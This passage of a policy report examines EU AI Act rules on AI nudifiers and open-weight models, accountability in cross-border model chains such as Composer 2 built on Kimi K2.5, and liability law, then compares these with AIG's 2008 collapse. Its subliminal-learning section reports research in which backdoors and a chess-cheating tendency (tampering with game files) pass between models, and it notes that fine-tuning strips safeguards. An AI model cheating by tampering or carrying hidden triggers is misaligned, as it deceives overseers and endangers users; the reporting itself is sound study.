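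- The provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent the result and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. For adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

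This gives a clear owner to the risk from chatbots without proper safeguards and from "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones. In both cases, there is a company to investigate and an authority that must enforce the ban and can fine the company or take the system off the market. The law is much less certain for fine-tuned open-weight models.

A developer such as Black Forest Labs could argue that its base model produces a picture of a particular private person only after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning is a significant technical modification. A regulator could reply that a change needing 20 pictures and 15 minutes isn't significant. The law doesn't define the term. Its preamble says that corrective measures should take account of how a system is released, including as open source, so the authorities can't expect a developer to recall copies. AlgorithmWatch (2026),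 a European research and advocacy organisation, warned before the law was adopted that the ban could go too far for open-source AI. It argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final wording meets much of this concern, but in doing so leaves more of the risk with people who modify the models.

The ban may also not cover many people who modify models. It applies to AI systems, and a LoRA file is only part of a model and does nothing until somebody combines it with the rest. The AI Act also defines placing something on the market as a commercial activity, even if the product is free. A person who uploads hundreds of models and collects tips might qualify, but a hobbyist who uploads one probably would not. The Act exempts personal use, so the case of a teenager who makes pictures of a classmate at home is left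 to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize producing and then publishing such images, but it doesn't cover images that the maker never publishes.

The ban does not list hosting itself. A site that only stores files is still covered by the Digital Services Act, but one that also lets visitors generate images on its servers could be running a prohibited system.

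Enforcement is also divided. The AI Office has authority over systems built into very large platforms, so it would handle a case like Grok's. A national authority would usually handle an app that a small company builds on someone else's open-weight model. Before the ban took effect, Lithuania's regulator told Tech Policy Press that the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities was not yet fully defined.

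Governments can fix unclear procedures and staff shortages under existing law. But even if every authority did its job perfectly, people would still have the copies from 14.9 million model downloads, and nobody would have the duty or the means to find them. The police can investigate once a picture appears, but if they can't identify who made it, the victim has nobody to sue. This is one argument for a compensation fund.

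### Whether to restrict open weights

The most direct way to avoid this situation is not to publish the weights of a dangerous model. The Centre for Future Generations wants developers to release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce the risks, with more openness for models that are demonstrably safer. It objects that each company now decides for itself. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1, which then scored higher than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check before DeepSeek released it.

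Supporters of open weights point out that closed models have drawbacks too. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and Casper and colleagues say the release of R1 made independent safety research on nearly state-of-the-art models possible. Open weights also matter to countries that can't train large models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a finding that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with the graphics chips AI requires. For the rest, the alternative to an open-weight model is usually to send their data to a foreign company's service.

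Gomes mainly argues that restricting models makes it harder for authorities to see how people use them. If people can't get a model openly, he expects them to turn to unofficial copies, foreign suppliers and tools their employers have forbidden, and the danger might be just as great.

His evidence is suggestive but indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced AI chips, which shows that people evade controls on hardware. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden public AI tools, but those tools may not have been open-weight models. The closer parallel is the reappearance on Hugging Face of models removed from Civitai, which shows that removing models from one site doesn't get rid of them. But Hugging Face is also a well-known public site, where regulators could still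 see the models, and far fewer reappeared there than were in the Oxford study.

Restrictions can also be worthwhile even if they only make a model less convenient to get. A determined person will probably find a private channel, but many of the people behind 14.9 million downloads may not have looked for one. Large numbers of casual users cause much of the harm from intimate images, so a modest obstacle could prevent a lot of it. It would do less against a small group trying to make a weapon, because they would need only one copy.

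Gomes also notes that restricting weights solves only part of the problem, since several companies let customers fine-tune closed models over the internet. The experiment with ten examples also worked on one of these models. But a company that runs the model can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and close the customer's account. These controls may fail, but a developer of open weights has neither the information nor the power to apply them.

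Gomes instead prefers building controls into the chips that run AI, which could keep records of large training runs and block unauthorised ones. Such controls would do little about the image models, because people can make one in minutes on hardware they already own. He accepts that existing chips and civil liberties both pose serious problems for the plan.

A less drastic option is to release a model in stages. The developer first offers it as an online service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. This gives the developer some information while it can still withhold the weights. But the online stage can't show what people will do once they can modify the model, so the developer itself would also need to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and test the results.

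### Making models resist tampering

So far, safeguards don't reliably survive fine-tuning. If they could, there would be less need to restrict open weights. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could remove existing safeguards within minutes. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make harmful changes so slow and expensive that fewer people manage them.

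The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that anyone modifying the model has to teach it that knowledge from scratch. In some experiments this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and one filtering system needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. That system also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found that its version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for general tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because the same knowledge helps people defend computers.

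Filtering training data only partly protects against models of real people. A developer can remove sexual pictures from the data, which should make an image model worse at producing them, although a modifier can add some back. But the person's face comes from the 20 pictures that the modifier supplies, which the developer cannot filter.

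## AI products built on models from several countries

Companies and hobbyists build on open-weight models, often from other countries. Before reaching a user, a model may pass through a hosting service, another company that trains it further, and a business that builds it into a product. This sequence is a model chain. If the chain crosses borders, no single authority can trace all of it, and someone harmed by the product may never have heard of most of the companies involved.

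### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

On 19 March 2026, the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its programming tool Cursor, which has more than a million daily users. The announcement described further training of "a base model" but did not name it. Within hours, an outside developer examining Cursor's data traffic found an identifier pointing to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January by Moonshot AI of Beijing. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe these events in a letter to Anysphere and quote an Anysphere founder calling the omission "a miss".

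Cursor and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, have both confirmed that Composer 2 is built on Kimi. According to Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor used Kimi on the servers of Fireworks AI, an American hosting firm, under "an authorized commercial partnership". According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared possible base models on how well they predicted its own code, their programming knowledge and their ability to keep track of a program's state. It then trained Kimi on a large body of code and on simulated Cursor sessions, where it rewarded good solutions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

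Suppose a Spanish manufacturer of electric wheelchairs uses Cursor to write its braking software.

| Link in the chain | Main law | Who could ask for documents | What the next link learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, China | Chinese law; the EU AI Act once the model is on the EU market | Chinese regulators; the AI Office | The weights, the licence and a published description |
| Fireworks AI, United States | American contract and general law | American courts and Congress | Whatever its contract provides |
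| Anysphere, United States | American consumer law; the EU AI Act for sales in the EU | American authorities and Congress; the AI Office or a national authority | At launch, only that there was a base model |
| Wheelchair manufacturer, Spain | EU product safety and liability law | Spanish authorities and courts | Probably nothing about how it wrote the software |

Chinese regulators are closest to the start of the chain, but China's main regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public in mainland China. It gives equal emphasis to development and security. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two for open-weight releases. Neither aim gives a Chinese regulator a duty towards a wheelchair user in Spain.

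In the United States, no agency is responsible for tracing the models inside commercial software. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers, but omitting a supplier's name is not necessarily misleading. The two House committees got further by demanding records showing how Anysphere had chosen Kimi, whether its staff had discussed disclosing the model's origin, and what it had agreed with Moonshot and Fireworks. They also demanded the results of any search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, or an explanation if nobody had searched.

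Congressional committees can compel an American company to answer questions, but they can't order it to change a product, and they have no authority over Moonshot. Publicity may still have had some effect. According to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described the general problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). Companies in a chain usually know their own suppliers and customers but can see little beyond them, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the "accountability horizon". Research on the problem of many hands often looks at people inside one organisation, whereas a supply chain consists of separate companies, joined by contracts and data flows, that each control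 only a part. Cobbe and her colleagues also warn that companies can exploit differences between countries' rules.

Composer 2 fits this description only in part. Anysphere knew what it had built on and could easily have named Kimi, which would have let its customers trace the product back one more company. Other chains are harder to reconstruct. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) observe in their final report that a company can adapt and rename a downloaded model and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a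 Chinese developer or had a contract with one, so no invoice or agreement would have shown an authority where the models were in use.

A renamed French or American model would be just as hard to trace as a renamed Chinese one, although the chairmen who signed the report present the problem as dependence on Beijing and are campaigning for American alternatives to Chinese models. An extreme case is Ox Alpha, a coding model that appeared on a popular platform in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the model's provider kept every prompt and did not identify itself.

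### Subliminal learning

A product can inherit faults from its base model. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers cited by the committees found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects. A customer who tested the code's security with only ordinary prompts would not notice this flaw.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless. Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", a process called distillation, because it is cheaper than training from scratch. In work released in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student still acquired the trait, an effect they named subliminal learning.

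The student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code instead of numbers. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

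In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complicated than a liking for owls. They fine-tuned a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. They also taught a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions.

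| What the teacher had | Student trained on the teacher's outputs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A favourite animal or tree | Named it over 60% of the time | 12% after training by a teacher with no favourite |
| A backdoor: French after a woman's name | French in 23.5% of answers to such prompts | 0.0% after a man's name |
| A tendency to hack a chess game | Tried to hack in 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the model before this training |
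| Skill at counting letters | 59.8% correct | 27.3% for the model before this training |

The students always fell short of their teachers, and how much they picked up depended heavily on the method. In the chess test and one version of the backdoor test, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. A company that trains on bought text would not normally have those probabilities.

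The effect works best when teacher and student start from the same base model. A short calculation shows why. Suppose fine-tuning moves the teacher's parameters away from the base by a small amount δ. On an unrelated prompt, this changes the teacher's output by about Jδ, where J records how strongly each parameter affects each part of the output. A student that still has the base parameters now adjusts them to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. If it reduces the squared difference, its first step is

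s = η Jᵀ J δ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To check whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did, multiply the two changes together:

δ · s = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. If Jδ is not zero, the student moves at least partly in the same direction as the teacher and may pick up its other traits. A student with a different base has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Real training involves many steps on sampled text, so the calculation explains the tendency but does not predict its size.

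Experiments broadly agree that a teacher model passes traits to a student mainly when the two share a base model. A GPT-4.1 teacher did not pass its preference for owls to a Qwen student, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and another family, OLMo, in either direction. But a shared base is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two had the same design but different starting parameters and training data order, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

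Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that many makers of image models use, but Tang and colleagues also saw it when they adjusted all of a model's parameters.

In a model chain, this means a company can read every line of its training data and find nothing wrong, yet its model can still acquire a fault from the model that wrote the data. No one has yet shown this happening in a commercial product. To judge the danger, the company would need to know whether the data came from a model with the same base as its own. A firm that trained its own copy of Kimi on code written by Composer 2 could not have learned from Anysphere's announcement whether the two models shared a base. The same condition makes a popular worry about distillation less likely to come true. The House committees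 accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but the Chinese and American models have different bases, so hidden traits should pass between them much less easily than visible abilities.

Checking the model may reveal a trait even when checking the data does not. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's parameters, without seeing the data. A company that holds the weights could use such a test, but the wheelchair manufacturer could not because it can access Composer 2 only as an online service.

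### Duties along the chain under the EU AI Act

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act regulates an agent built on another company's model as two objects, the model and the system, and gives the provider of each its own duties. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, selling the system in the EU also counts as placing the model on the EU market. Moonshot can therefore come under the Act without dealing with any European customers. If Moonshot had clearly excluded the EU, the Commission's guidelines would treat the company that brought the model into the EU as the model's provider.

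The EU AI Act requires a model provider to give companies that build on its model documentation of what the model can and can't do. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that keeps the technical documentation available for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. The representative gives regulators a contact in the EU, but it can't repair the model and may know only what the provider tells it.

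Neither device applies to a free and open-source model unless the model poses systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion of them work on any one token. Moonshot has reported training it on about 30 trillion tokens in all, so the usual estimate gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Kimi was trained with less than the 10²⁵ floating-point operations at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. If its licence qualifies as free and open-source, Moonshot, its developer, does not have to appoint a representative in the EU or give documentation to Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Moonshot could lose this exemption if it charges for the model through its partnership with Fireworks and Cursor.

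The Act may work better further along the chain. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor would then have used three times as much computing power as went into the base, or nine times the one-third threshold, so Anysphere would normally count as the provider of a modified general-purpose model. Because it is an American company and its model isn't open, it would have to appoint a representative.

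The total would be around 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Act counts training cumulatively, so on these rough figures Composer 2 would be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though Kimi is not. Anysphere would then have to assess the model's systemic risks, including any inherited from Kimi. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so this model alone would not make the law apply.

Anysphere could argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, since its technical report describes it as specialised entirely in coding. It might lose that argument, because programming covers many tasks and the model also follows instructions in ordinary language. If Composer 2 is a general-purpose model without systemic risk, Anysphere would only have to document its modification, as a supplement to Moonshot's documentation, which Moonshot may never have been required to write.

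### Which authority supervises the product

The AI Office has exclusive authority over a model and a system from the same developer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this also applies when two companies in the same group developed them. National authorities still supervise most products built on an unrelated company's model.

Who supervises Cursor therefore depends partly on the threshold. If Anysphere is the provider of a modified model, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool. If it isn't, the AI Office supervises Kimi and a national authority supervises the tool. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Faisal reports that the two companies now work together on the Grok models. The AI Office would also supervise both the model and the tool in a version of Cursor built on Grok, because both would come from the same corporate group.

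The rule works well for companies that make everything themselves, but their supply chains have no missing party. If a Lisbon company builds a recruitment tool on Alibaba's Qwen, the Portuguese authority can question the company and inspect the tool, but the information it needs about the model is in China. For high-risk systems such as this one, the Act lets a national authority that can't get the information ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office can demand information from Alibaba or test the model itself, which is easier with open weights because anyone can download them. The office can therefore work around an uncooperative developer, at least if its staff have time for a request about one small company's product.

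A coding tool is usually not high-risk, so this route would not be open for Cursor. A national authority that supervised the tool would have little to enforce beyond transparency requirements. The braking software could still be dangerous, even though someone would have supervised each part of the chain.

### Liability for a victim in the EU

The AI Act does not compensate anyone, so an injured person has to rely on liability law. The revised Product Liability Directive deals with missing parties by naming substitutes in order:

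- The manufacturer of a defective product is liable wherever it is based. So is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too.
- If there is neither, the injured person can claim from the fulfilment service, the firm that stores, packs and dispatches the goods.
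- If the injured person can't identify any of these in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. Some online marketplaces are in the same position.

If the wheelchair's brakes fail and the user breaks a leg, the Spanish manufacturer is liable even if it was careful. The user doesn't need to know that Cursor, Fireworks or Moonshot exists. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the user has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence most countries allow. That defence should fail if ordinary tests would have caught the brake fault. It would be more persuasive if the fault were a backdoor triggered by a rare combination of events.

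The wheelchair user can probably claim only against the manufacturer. Composer 2 wrote the braking software but isn't part of the wheelchair, so it is doubtful whether Anysphere or Moonshot made a component. The manufacturer could sue Anysphere under their contract, but the contract may limit what it can recover. The user is compensated, but the company that could correct the model may pay nothing, so it has less reason to correct it.

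Liability is harder to enforce for a product that runs on the model. A small American company might, for example, sell Europeans an online assistant that advises them on their medicines and runs on a fine-tuned version of Kimi. The Product Liability Directive covers online software, but because customers buy the service directly, there may be no importer or distributor to hold liable, and fulfilment services handle only physical goods. An authorised representative would give a patient harmed by the advice someone in the EU to sue, but the AI Act doesn't require the company to appoint one for a system that isn't high-risk. The patient can sue the company in a European court but then has to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. If the company has closed, the directive allows member states to pay from a compensation fund but doesn't oblige them to have one.

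The patient might sue Moonshot instead, as the maker of a component. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. The exemption would not cover a model that Moonshot licensed for money. If the company downloaded Kimi for free, Moonshot has a better argument, although a court might find that Moonshot publishes free models to sell other services. Where the exemption applies, the company that built the product remains liable for the defect in the open-source part. This rule is sensible because it protects volunteers and puts the responsibility on whoever chose to use their work, but it leaves the patient to seek compensation from a company that may be unable to pay.

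Much of the damage a coding tool could do falls outside the directive, which entitles only people, not companies, to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted private data. If insecure code lets thieves into a firm's customer records, the firm must rely on its contracts to recover its losses. Its customers may have a claim against the firm under data protection law.

The AI Liability Directive, the companion proposal of 2022 that the European Commission later withdrew, was meant for claims like these, which require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. It would have helped people harmed by a high-risk system whose operator they could identify, including victims of discrimination. It would have helped the medicine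 patient less, because that patient already has a claim without proving fault and mainly lacks a defendant within reach.

### Liability for a victim elsewhere

The EU's directive covers products placed on the EU market, so a person hurt by the same wheelchair in another country depends on that country's law. Brazil's consumer code makes importers and manufacturers, Brazilian or foreign, liable without fault, so a Brazilian user of the Spanish wheelchair would have much the same claim as a Spanish user. American law differs from state to state, and courts there have disagreed about whether software is a product. In a country without strict liability, the user would have to prove that someone in the supply chain was careless, and the records that might show it are in Spain, California and Beijing.

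The user of an online service faces the same difficulties as the European patient, and some others. A company that sells the medicine assistant only outside the EU has no reason to appoint an EU representative, and the AI Office has no authority over the system. Kimi may still come under the Act because other companies use it in Europe. If the AI Office made Moonshot publish a corrected version, people everywhere could use it. But the Office would be acting for the European market, and it could not make companies in São Paulo or Nairobi replace a copy they had already downloaded.

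## AIG and the 2008 financial crisis

Like the companies in a model chain, banks before 2008 knew little about risks beyond the firms they dealt with directly. Many had bought protection against mortgage losses from American International Group (AIG), an insurance group with over $1 trillion in assets, without knowing how much AIG had promised to others. When AIG ran out of cash in September 2008, the US government rescued it because officials feared that the banks relying on AIG would fail too.

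### Credit default swaps

AIG sold the protection through credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a borrower fails to repay a particular loan or bond. For example, a bank that holds a $100 million bond backed by home loans might pay $200,000 a year for protection. If the borrowers default and the bond's value falls to $40 million, the seller pays the bank $60 million.

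A swap can cost the seller a lot of money before anyone defaults. Many contracts require the seller to hand over collateral, usually cash that the buyer holds as security, when the bond's market price falls. If the bond in the example drops to $90 million, the seller must hand over $10 million. A seller with 500 such contracts would suddenly need $5 billion, which is fifty times the $100 million it earns in fees each year.

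A home insurer can expect most of its customers' houses not to burn down in the same year. Mortgage bonds, however, tend to lose value together, so a seller of swaps on them may face demands from all its buyers at once. Insurers must also hold reserves against future claims, but sellers of swaps did not have to.

### How AIG ran out of cash

A subsidiary called AIG Financial Products sold the swaps and did much of its business in London. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that AIG's senior managers did not understand the terms or risks of the company's $79 billion exposure to mortgage-related securities. It also found that AIG had posted no collateral at the outset, set aside no capital and bought no protection of its own. Insurance Journal reprinted the Commission's conclusions in *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded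 About AIG’s Failure* (2011).

The acting head of AIG's federal supervisor later told Congress that AIG stopped writing new swaps of this kind in 2005, according to emptywheel's live account of the hearing (2009). But the old contracts were still in force when house prices fell. In July 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion in collateral, as ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) recounts from the Commission's report. By mid-August 2008, AIG had posted $16.5 billion, about a fifth of the amount it had insured.

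The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) describes how the cost of collateral put pressure on AIG's credit rating, and how a weaker rating entitled buyers to still more collateral. AIG's insurance subsidiaries had plenty of assets, but the parent company could not simply take them to cover its shortage, because state regulators were doing their job and protecting those assets for policyholders.

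On 16 September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had never supervised AIG, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80%. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury authorised $182.3 billion in total aid, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The government eventually got its money back and, by the Treasury's count, made a profit of about $22.7 billion, but as late as 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion.

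### AIG's supervisors

U.S. state insurance regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies one by one, but AIG Financial Products was not an insurance company. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 had put most swaps between large firms outside the authority of federal market regulators. The Commission concluded that the act also barred states from regulating AIG's swaps as insurance, although the swaps worked much like insurance policies. If the states had been able to do so, AIG would have had to hold capital against the swaps and could not have agreed to post collateral on them.

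The Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, was the federal supervisor of the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank. That bank had total assets of $1.1 billion in 2010, roughly a thousandth of the group's assets at their peak. The Commission thought AIG had deliberately picked a weak regulator. It found that the office lacked the ability to supervise such a large and complex company, did not recognise the danger in the swaps, and did not understand that its responsibility extended to AIG Financial Products.

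The Office of Thrift Supervision argued that its oversight of AIG Financial Products was limited because nobody regulated the market for credit derivatives, according to *US regulation*, a news report on its reply to critics. Yet its acting director, Scott Polakoff, told a Senate committee in March 2009 that the office should accept some responsibility, according to Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*. Both statements came after AIG's collapse, when the office had its reputation to protect. Its earlier conduct is better evidence, because it had claimed the duty of supervising AIG as a group in 2005, when it persuaded European authorities that it was capable of doing so.

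### Britain's three authorities

In Britain, three bodies shared responsibility for financial stability. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual firms and their treatment of customers, the Bank of England monitored the financial system, and the Treasury maintained the legal framework. During the crisis, the government had to part-nationalise two of the world's largest banks, and its interventions cost hundreds of billions of pounds.

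The UK Treasury's *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) concluded that "no single institution has the responsibility, authority or powers" to monitor the whole financial system and respond to dangerous trends. The Financial Services Authority had extensive powers, but only over individual firms. The Bank of England was nominally responsible for stability but had few means of achieving it. Parliament gave the Bank a formal stability objective in 2009, which, according to the paper, made matters worse by adding responsibility without power. The Treasury had no clear duty to deal with a crisis, even one that put tens of billions of pounds of public money at risk.

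Supervising each firm separately does not protect the financial system. Suppose ten banks each have £100 billion of similar assets and £5 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and the rules require capital equal to 5% of assets. If asset prices fall by 1%, each bank has £99 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital. It can get back to 5% by selling £19 billion of assets and paying off debt. A supervisor responsible for one bank would approve. But when all ten banks sell, they put £190 billion of assets on the market, prices fall further, and they have to sell again.

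This is an interaction risk, so somebody has to look at all ten banks to see it. A body with that task is called a macroprudential authority, while supervisors of single firms are called microprudential.

The Treasury paper was partly political, because a new government wrote it about a system that its opponents had built. The chancellor, George Osborne, complained in a speech quoted by Gibson Dunn that "when the crunch came no one knew who was in charge". But Adair Turner, who chaired the FSA, and Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank, had already described the same gap, which they called "underlap". Turner also admitted that the FSA had supervised individual firms badly, with too much box-ticking and too little thought about how they made their money.

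### Whether the risk was orphaned

The Commission rejected the idea that regulators had been powerless. It wrote that they had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it", and that where they lacked authority they could have asked for it. Its three examples concern the big investment banks, Citigroup and mortgage securitization. AIG is not among them, but in its separate findings on AIG, the Commission likewise blamed the Office of Thrift Supervision for failing to use the authority it had.

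On that evidence, the risk that AIG itself would fail had a clear institutional owner. The office had accepted the duty to supervise the group, and could have examined the swaps and pressed AIG to hold more cash. It failed partly through neglect and partly because it lacked expertise, a problem similar to that of the city with two food inspectors.

AIG's losses outside the swap business support this reading. Its insurance subsidiaries had lent out securities and invested much of the cash collateral in mortgage bonds, which then lost value. Insurance regulators supervised those subsidiaries, so a missing regulator is a poor explanation for these losses.

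It was less clear who was responsible for the danger to the rest of the financial system. AIG had a federal supervisor only because it owned a small savings bank. A company that sold the same swaps without owning a savings bank might have had no group supervisor, and the 2000 law would still have kept regulators away from the swaps.

Nobody was adding up the buyers' exposures either. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that some foreign banks used AIG's swaps to satisfy their own capital rules. The swaps made each bank look safer to its supervisor, who could check that bank's contracts and find them in order without learning how many other banks depended on AIG. A month before Lehman Brothers collapsed, even the New York Fed, one of the best-informed institutions in the market, was still trying to find out about the exposures created by the investment bank's more than 900,000 derivatives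 contracts.

If the Office of Thrift Supervision had done its job fully, AIG might have survived, but the system would still have been exposed to the next large seller, and no institution was responsible for that part of the risk. The Commission's reply is that regulators could have sought more authority. That is a fair criticism of the officials, but a body that still needs a new law from Congress does not yet have power over the risk. The British case is clearer because the Bank could have done everything the law allowed and still had no tools to restrain lending across the whole system.

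Some members of the Commission doubted that any of this was central to the crisis. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that only the six Democrats among its ten members endorsed the report. One dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed decades of government policy that promoted home ownership and wrote that the Commission had never found evidence that unregulated derivatives were a significant cause, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). If he is right, regulating swaps would have prevented much less harm than the majority believed, though the gap would still have had no owner.

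### The two new macroprudential bodies

The United States responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, put swaps under federal market regulators and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of the existing agencies meet. Britain abolished the FSA and created the Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England. The committee has had full legal powers since 2013.

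| | US Financial Stability Oversight Council | UK Financial Policy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | The Treasury Secretary, who chairs it; the heads of eight federal regulators; an insurance expert | Six Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and five outside experts |
| Non-voting members | Two federal officials and three state regulators | A Treasury official |
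| Binding powers | Can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision | Sets an extra capital requirement for banks; can order regulators to use certain other tools |
| Advice | Can recommend new standards to regulators, which may decline | Can make recommendations to anyone; the two main financial regulators must comply or explain why not |
| Reach beyond regulated firms | Can bring in a single company, if its business is mainly financial; can ask Congress for a law | Can advise the Treasury to extend regulation to new activities |

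The Council can bring a company under supervision when no federal agency supervises it for financial safety, which was roughly AIG's situation. But it can't make its own members change their rules, and each member runs an agency with its own authority to protect. The Committee can give orders to regulators about the firms they already oversee, but it needs the Treasury and Parliament to extend regulation to a new kind of firm.

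The Committee uses its power regularly. Its main tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, which it raises in good times and lowers in bad ones. It recently kept the buffer at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). Suppose the ten banks in the earlier example had needed 7% capital instead of 5%. After the same loss, each would still have £6 billion. If the Committee then lowered the requirement to 5%, none of them would have to sell anything. Real buffers work on the same principle, but their size depends on how risky the assets are.

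The Committee's record outside banking is mixed. In September 2022 British government bond prices fell sharply, and funds that many pension schemes used to match their future payments had to sell bonds to meet demands for collateral. The Bank of England had to buy bonds in response. Many of these funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, so British regulators did not supervise them directly. The Committee had looked at the risk in 2018 but did not get enough done in the four years that followed. Regulators later made the funds hold more cash and other reserves. Bank officials believe this has helped make the bond market more stable, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025).

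### How the US Council lost its designated companies

The Council has used its power to designate individual companies only four times, all in 2013 and 2014. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, lists the companies as AIG, GE Capital and the insurers Prudential and MetLife. None of them is still designated.

MetLife sued, and a federal court overturned its designation in 2016. The court objected that the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble or weighed the costs of designation. The government appealed, then dropped the case after Donald Trump became president. The Council itself lifted the designations of GE Capital, which had sold most of its lending business, and later Prudential. The Federal Reserve supervised AIG from July 2013 until September 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017).

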